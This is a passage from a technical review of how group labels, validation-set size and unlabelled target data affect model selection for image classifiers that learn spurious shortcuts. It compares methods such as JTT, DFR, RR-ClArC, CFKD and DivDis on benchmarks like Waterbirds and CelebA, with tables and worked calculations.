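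| Waterbirds: BR-DRO (bottleneck) | 69.3 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Waterbirds: BR-DRO ($\ell_2$) | 68.9 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| CelebA: JTT | 42.1 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| CelebA: CVaR DRO | 33.6 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| CelebA: LfF | 34.0 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
| CelebA: BR-DRO (bottleneck) | 52.4 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| CelebA: BR-DRO ($\ell_2$) | 55.8 | 63.5 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

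With a tenth of the labels, every method recovers at least 88% of the difference between the first and last columns. This agrees with the JTT experiment. The choice of method also matters less with labels. Without them, the $\ell_2$ version of BR-DRO beats JTT by 13.7 points on CelebA, but with a tenth of them the two are practically equal.

The results at 2% and 5% are harder to interpret, because the selection score changed along with the number of labels. The paper describes the score as a mean, weighted by $p$, of average accuracy on all the validation data and worst-group accuracy on the labelled fraction. The natural reading is

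$$S_p(f) = (1-p)\,\mathrm{Avg}(f) + p\,\mathrm{WGA}_p(f).$$

With few labels, worst-group accuracy then counts for almost nothing. The two invented CelebA checkpoints from earlier had average accuracies of 96.1% and 92.2% and worst-group accuracies of 45% and 85%. Even if the developer measured all four numbers perfectly, this score would prefer the second checkpoint only when

$$40\,p > 3.9\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 8.9\%.$$

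The weak results at 2% and 5% may therefore come partly from the low weight and not only from the shortage of labels. The low weight also usefully shrinks the noise from a tiny group. The experiment would have had to vary the weight and the number of labels independently to separate their effects.

### Methods designed for few labels

SELF finetunes only the last layer and uses group labels only for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues cut these labels to 1% of the usual number, leaving 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. They report that SELF remained robust and kept more of its performance than DFR did when they cut DFR's retraining labels in the same way.

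Samples this small can hardly measure worst-group accuracy. If LaBonte and colleagues drew them at random, the 6 Waterbirds images would include no waterbird on land about half the time, and the 99 CelebA images would include no blond man about 40% of the time. More likely, SELF can be tuned with so few labels because its results depend little on its settings. The search covered only 27 combinations of three numbers of examples, three learning rates and three early checkpoints, and none of them changed the network's features. Being easy to tune is still useful to a developer, but it is a property of SELF, and six labels might not be enough to tune JTT.

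DFR depends more on the number of labels because it fits the last layer to them. When each group has few examples, errors in those examples directly affect the model's weights. Kirichenko and colleagues assumed a validation set of the usual size when they advised fitting a model with group labels.

A third approach is to use a few group labels to predict the missing ones. Spread Spurious Attribute, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2022, assigns predicted group labels, or pseudo-labels, to unannotated examples and then trains with distributionally robust optimization on the resulting groups. LaBonte and colleagues list it among the methods that need only partial group annotations, but also among those that use group labels for model selection, so it still needs a labelled validation set.

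Pseudo-labels also bring back the problem that Stromberg and colleagues studied. When even a small share of attribute labels is wrong, many of the examples labelled as belonging to a minority group actually come from the majority. A predictor of the spurious attribute must therefore be very accurate for its labels to isolate a small group.

### When worst-group tuning backfires

If the worst-group score is noisy enough, a developer may do better tuning by a score that covers all the data. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (*Shaky Prepend*, 2026) tested this in multi-group learning, where one predictor must do well on many groups that may overlap. They used simulated data on a line, with intervals as groups, and arranged the intervals so that the predictor with the lowest total loss was not the one with the lowest worst-group loss. They tuned several methods by each score and repeated the experiment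 20 times.

Tuning by worst-group loss lowered worst-group loss with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260. It failed most clearly with Sleeping Expert, a method that chooses its predictions partly at random. Tuning this method by worst-group loss produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning it by total loss. Zhang and colleagues advise developers with plenty of validation data to tune for the measure they care about, and suggest that total loss is often more reliable when data are scarce.

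This advice does not carry over directly to the image benchmarks. Selecting by average accuracy avoids the noise of a small group, but it favours the wrong models whenever the average hides the minority group's errors. On CelebA, that bias lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by about 40 points. The standard error of an accuracy measured on nine blond men is about 12 points, so worst-group accuracy was the better criterion despite its noise. In the simulation, the two scores disagreed less, and noise could outweigh bias. The simulation also reduced the training data, which makes the predictors less stable, so the small validation sample may not be the only cause of its result.

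Having many groups causes a similar problem even when none is tiny. Suppose a model has 85% accuracy on every group and the validation set has 100 examples of each. With four groups, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 81% on average. With 400 groups, it will average between 73% and 74%, because more groups give more chances for an unusually low score. The developer would then be choosing models largely by whichever group happened to score lowest.

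For *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built 12 datasets with 400 groups each by combining 20 classes with 20 styles. They used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of another image. For tuning, they propose "Top-M worst group accuracy", which averages over several of the worst groups instead of using only the lowest. They report that this makes tuning more stable and, when there are many groups, improves final worst-group accuracy.

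Averaging accuracy over several groups reduces noise by pooling their examples. At 85% accuracy, the average over four groups of 13 examples has a standard error of about 5 points, half that of a single group, although the gain is smaller when the developer picks the groups for their low scores. But an average can hide one severe failure. A model with 40% accuracy on one group and 80% on four others averages 72%, so it would rank above a model with 70% on all five. On benchmarks with only four groups, averaging over even two or three of them would lose much of the focus on the worst one.

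### The cost of labelling and the choice of attribute

The number of images that people must label depends on how rare the smallest group is. To measure 85% accuracy with a standard error of 5 points, a developer needs 51 examples from that group. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA validation set, so finding 51 at random would require checking about 5,600 photographs. Since the class labels are already known, an annotator could look only at blond people, of whom 6% are men, and would need to check about 860 photographs, or about half a percent of the 162,770 training images that must be labelled for group DRO.

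Even when labelling takes less work, someone must still know which attribute to label. The annotator in this example searches for men because someone already knows that gender is the spurious attribute in CelebA. If the annotator marked a harmless attribute instead, the worst-group score would be just as precise, but the model with the best score could still fail on blond men.

Even labels for the right attributes can define the groups too coarsely. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a test on CivilComments that adds groups for pairs of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians, raising the number of groups from 16 to 72. Worst-group accuracy fell from 69.4% to 60.5% for JTT and from 70.0% to 63.0% for group DRO, which had used the identity labels in training. Some decline is expected, because adding groups cannot raise the minimum and the new groups are smaller.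 But a developer who tuned and tested only on the original 16 groups would have missed the low accuracy on some of these combinations.

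## Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Group labels on a validation set protect only against the shortcuts they describe, so how much model selection can help depends on which shortcuts the developer knows about. If the shortcut is known and labelled, the developer can select models by worst-group accuracy, and the main difficulty is that the smallest group has few examples. If it is known but unlabelled, the developer can label a small part of the validation set or infer the groups.

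If the shortcut is unknown, the developer has no attribute to label. The developer can still select a model using class labels or inferred groups, but cannot determine which feature is spurious from images and class labels alone. That requires other information, such as a person's review of explanations of the model's predictions, or data from a new source.

Real projects can fall into more than one of these situations, because a developer who has labelled one shortcut may be unaware of another.

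### Labels for one of two shortcuts

Suppose photographs of birds have two spurious attributes, the background and a photographer's mark in the corner. Each matches the bird's class in 95% of images, and the two are independent within a class. Annotators have labelled the background, but nobody has noticed the mark. The table gives the accuracy of three hypothetical models. Each model's accuracy is the same for both classes.

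| | Both fit | Only background fits | Only mark fits | Neither fits | Worst group by background | Worst group by mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each class | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% | | |
| Model A (uses the mark) | 98 | 20 | 98 | 20 | **94.1** | **20** |
| Model B (uses the background) | 98 | 98 | 20 | 20 | **20** | **94.1** |
| Model C (uses neither) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | **90** | **90** |

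Selecting by worst-group accuracy with the background labels correctly rejects model B, but then picks A over C. Model A misclassifies 80% of the birds whose mark does not fit, but those birds make up only 5% of every background group, so the errors barely lower any group's accuracy.

A simple bound shows how little the labels guarantee. If a model has accuracy $w$ on a labelled group, and an unlabelled subgroup makes up a share $s$ of that group, then

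$$\text{accuracy on the subgroup} \;\ge\; \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-w}{s}\right),$$

because in the worst case all the group's errors fall on the subgroup. At 85% accuracy, which is close to many of the better results on Waterbirds and CelebA, the bound is zero for any subgroup that makes up 15% of its group or less. Worst-group accuracy for one attribute therefore guarantees nothing about a small minority group defined by another. It can still be informative if the two attributes tend to break the correlation in the same images.

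### Finding groups with an explanation tool

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tests whether an explanation tool can supply the missing group labels when data are scarce. It uses five image datasets, two of them medical.

| Dataset | Classes | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
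| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For the first four datasets, Delzer and Bender kept only 800 training and 200 validation images and made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label for 98% of the images in each class, which leaves two minority groups with 8 training images and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other 98 to 2, which leaves one minority group of that size. Follicles has 1,507 images and a natural, weaker correlation, which they left unchanged. This gives nine settings.

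The tool is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It starts with an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an image, or each unit in an inner layer of the network, contributed to a prediction. The scores for image $i$ form a map $h_i$. SpRAy then measures how similar the maps are, for instance by

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and groups similar maps into clusters. If a network classifies some faces by the mouth and others by the watermark, the two sets of maps should form separate clusters. A person inspects the clusters, decides which ones reflect the shortcut, and labels all the images in a cluster at once.

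This produced usable labels in five of the nine settings. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. The labels were nearly perfect on Squares, but much worse where the shortcut was subtle. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, they assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, and only 20% of those belonged there. As in the calculations by Stromberg and colleagues, misassigned images from a large group outnumbered the correctly assigned images in a small one.

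Some clusters followed unplanned features. On CelebA Blond, the images often separated by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, they separated by a black bar that covers part of some images and appeared only in images of healthy tissue. Either feature could be a real second shortcut, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and could measure accuracy only on groups defined by the shortcut they had chosen in advance.

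SpRAy is therefore better suited to known but unlabelled shortcuts than to unknown ones. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would find the same clusters.

### Five ways to correct a biased network

For each setting, Delzer and Bender trained one network by ERM and then tried to correct it with five methods. They used two of these, group DRO and DFR, in less favourable forms than usual. Group DRO continued training the already biased network, and DFR took its balanced set from the training images instead of held-out ones.

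Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) uses group labels to estimate a direction $v$ in the network's features along which images with and without the spurious attribute differ. It then replaces the features $a$ of every image by

$$a' = a - v v^\top (a - z),$$

where $v$ has length one and $z$ is the average feature vector of images without the attribute. All images then have the same value along $v$, so the later layers can no longer use it. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) keeps the features but retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output changes along $v$.

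Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the network was probably responding to a shortcut, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original class label.

For the four methods that need group labels, Delzer and Bender selected models by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. For CFKD, they used the share of altered images for which the teacher agreed that the class had changed. The table gives average group accuracy on the test set. Where a cell has two numbers, the first comes from true group labels and the second from SpRAy's.

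| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
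| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, but its teacher was a network trained on data with groups of equal size. Information about the groups entered through this teacher, so the experiment does not show how well a human expert would do as the teacher. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so this is not a fully independent test. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD brought no improvement, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because judging altered tissue images takes medical expertise.

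RR-ClArC loses an average of 3.4 points across these five settings when SpRAy's labels replace the true ones, about the same as P-ClArC and DFR. Its results range from a gain of 7.2 points to a loss of 11.7. The gain came on symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels are almost identical, so better labels cannot explain it. Each setting used one network with no repeated runs, so differences of a few points are little evidence that one method is better than another.

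### When validation scores stop predicting test scores

Delzer and Bender traced much of this instability to model selection. They compared the validation and test scores of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores in a setting. On symmetric Squares, the validation scores roughly correlated with the test scores but were too high.

On Follicles, validation scores were an unreliable guide to test scores even with true labels. Models with similar validation scores had quite different test scores, and some did worse than the uncorrected network, although the top-ranked model was also the best on the test set. With SpRAy labels, validation scores no longer predicted test scores, and Delzer and Bender compare selecting a model by its validation score to picking one at random. The selected model reached 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

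These comparisons may overstate the problem somewhat. The 20 best models have similar validation scores, so any relationship will look weaker among them than across the whole search. However, a developer always chooses the final model from the top candidates, where the score most needs to work.

On CelebA Smiling, wrong labels did more damage in selection than in fitting, a comparison that Stromberg and colleagues did not make. The 20 RR-ClArC candidates trained with noisy SpRAy labels included one that came close to the best result with true labels, but selection with the same noisy labels picked a model that reached only 57.0%.

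Very small groups can make validation scores unreliable even when their labels are correct. In the symmetric settings, one minority image changes the validation score by 12.5 points, as much as 49 images from a majority group. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, P-ClArC had its highest validation scores when applied to an early layer of the network, but its highest test scores when applied to a middle layer.

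Group DRO and DFR used the same validation images but gave steadier results. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the two methods having fewer hyperparameters, which leaves fewer chances to find a model that classifies the few minority images correctly by luck. They compared five penalty strengths for group DRO and tuned no settings for DFR. P-ClArC has at least 52 combinations of network layer, class and way of estimating $v$. RR-ClArC has those choices plus the form of its penalty and the penalty's strength, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 million.

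If each model guessed independently on the four minority images of a symmetric setting, the chance that at least one model would classify all four correctly would be 28% with 5 models and 97% with 52.

The explanation is plausible, but Delzer and Bender did not test it by repeating the RR-ClArC search with fewer settings. They also chose among several hundred epochs for group DRO, so group DRO had more candidate models than its five penalty strengths suggest, though models from neighbouring epochs are similar. DFR was steady partly because it changed so little. In most settings the network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, so DFR had almost no error to learn from. A small search also does not guarantee a better model, since RR-ClArC still averages 75.8% across the five settings with SpRAy labels, against 70.2% for group DRO.

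### Groups missing from the validation set

Even perfect group labels cannot help with model selection if the validation set contains no examples of the groups that matter. Tsirigotis and colleagues created this situation with sMPI3D, a dataset of photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. The class is the object's shape, the spurious attribute is its colour, and there are six of each. In the training and validation data, each shape appears in only $C$ of the six colours. The test set covers all 36 combinations equally, so the training data might include red cubes and blue spheres while blue cubes appear only in the test set.

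Worst-group accuracy on this validation set is the lowest accuracy among only the combinations seen in training, so colour labels cannot help any method select a better model. They also cannot help group DRO learn the missing groups, because a group without examples has no loss to minimize.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over all 36 groups, not worst-group accuracy, for five random choices of the missing combinations. The first row shows the score of a hypothetical classifier that is right on every familiar combination and wrong on every new one.

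| | $C = 2$ | $C = 3$ | $C = 4$ | $C = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on familiar combinations only | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| ERM | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| JTT | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| Logit correction | 31.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 94.6 |
| uLA | 59.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

With three colours per shape, group DRO, ERM and JTT all score just under 50%. Guessing among six shapes on the new combinations would have added about 8 points, so these models probably do worse than guessing there, likely because they use colour to rule out shapes. If only three shapes are blue in training, a network that has learned this will always be wrong about a blue object of another shape.

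uLA, which adjusts for the predictions of a limited classifier, scores 80.5%. It must therefore classify at least 61% of the new combinations correctly. But Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute its lead to self-supervised pretraining, not to its treatment of the shortcut. A simple linear classifier on the pretrained features already reached 66.1%. They also tried using true colour labels for the adjustment in place of the limited classifier's predictions, and found a large gap between the two versions. They conclude that extracting the spurious attribute remains an open problem when combinations are missing. The result is therefore no evidence that uLA's selection score works in this situation.

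The pretraining may also have helped against this particular shortcut, because the network learned to match altered copies of each photograph, including recoloured and grey ones. Tsirigotis and colleagues found that a linear classifier could still predict colour from the features with 87.2% accuracy. Even so, the pretraining could have made colour less dominant, and it might not help as much with a different shortcut.

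This comparison does not include another possible use of colour labels. A developer could remove one colour per shape from the training data and select models by their accuracy on the removed combinations. This resembles leaving out one domain at a time, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested. However, it works only if someone has identified colour as the attribute to divide by.

### Asking for labels where models disagree

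The developer can also wait until after training to ask for labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, a method that trains several classifiers to follow different rules and then uses a few labels to choose between them.

They start from the set of all models with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training distribution $p$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

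When $\varepsilon$ is small, any two models in this set make almost the same predictions on data from $p$. A validation set from the same distribution therefore cannot separate them, even if one recognises cows and the other recognises grass. To tell them apart, DivDis needs unlabelled target data, which is data from the setting where the model will be used, such as photographs that include cows in a desert.

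DivDis trains one network with several final layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction $\hat y_i$. All heads learn to fit the labelled training data. On the target data, training pushes the predictions of each pair of heads towards independence by minimizing their mutual information:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\, p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

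This term is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head that reversed all of another's answers would always disagree with it while using the same feature. Another term keeps each head from predicting a single class for all the target data.

The developer then has a person assign ordinary class labels to the few target examples on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. The annotator only has to say whether an image shows a cow and doesn't need to know that the background matters, so this approach can work for a shortcut that nobody has named.

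Few labels are needed because each is for an image on which the two heads disagree, and with two classes, exactly one head must be right. If the better head is right on 70% of these images, it scores higher on a sample of 16 about 93% of the time. If the heads disagreed on only a tenth of all images, 16 chosen at random would include fewer than two disagreements on average. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, and in one experiment a single label was enough.

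One test of DivDis used a version of Waterbirds whose training set contained no minority examples, with the original validation images as unlabelled target data. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. In experiments of this kind on Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels also outperformed DFR and ERM with 128.

Lee and colleagues measured how hyperparameter choice affected DivDis on the standard benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.6% when they tuned by worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when they tuned by average accuracy on target data, a much smaller drop than JTT's. They also found that average accuracy on held-out training data was a good guide for setting the weights of the loss terms. The choice between heads still depends on the labelled disagreements, so this finding is consistent with their argument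 about validation data.

On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% whether or not it was tuned with group labels, far below the 81.1% that JTT reaches with them. The method may fit CelebA poorly because gender alone is a bad rule for hair colour there. Calling every woman blond would misclassify the non-blond women, the largest group, so training does not produce two rules that both fit the data. Lee and colleagues note that the heads will not differ if only one rule fits the training set well.

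More generally, DivDis also depends on minority examples, although it needs them in the unlabelled data. If every cow in the target data stands on grass, the animal rule and the background rule agree on every image, so labelling images can't show which rule is correct. A few exceptions may not be enough. In a simplified setting, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) shows that a version of DivDis that learns its rules one at a time finds the correct rule only when the target data are balanced.

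The loss function explains why. Suppose the two classes are equally common and background fits class in 95% of the target images. A perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier then agree 95% of the time, and their mutual information is

$$1 + 0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits},$$

out of a maximum of 1. Training therefore penalises exactly the pair of rules it is supposed to find. With balanced data the penalty on this pair is zero. The evenly divided Waterbirds validation set meets this condition unusually well.

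The number of heads is another limitation. Two heads can represent two rules, and if both rules depend on a third feature that nobody has noticed, examining where the heads disagree will not reveal it.

Still, collecting unlabelled data from a new source can be much easier than finding and labelling minority examples. On Camelyon17-WILDS, a much larger tumour dataset than the one Delzer and Bender used, Lee and colleagues had 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital absent from the labelled data. Without anyone having to specify which differences between hospitals were misleading, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data.

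But the new source has to break the correlation. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Images from another hospital that treats patients before X-raying them would show the same pattern, and a developer who did not know about the drains would have no reason to look for a different source.
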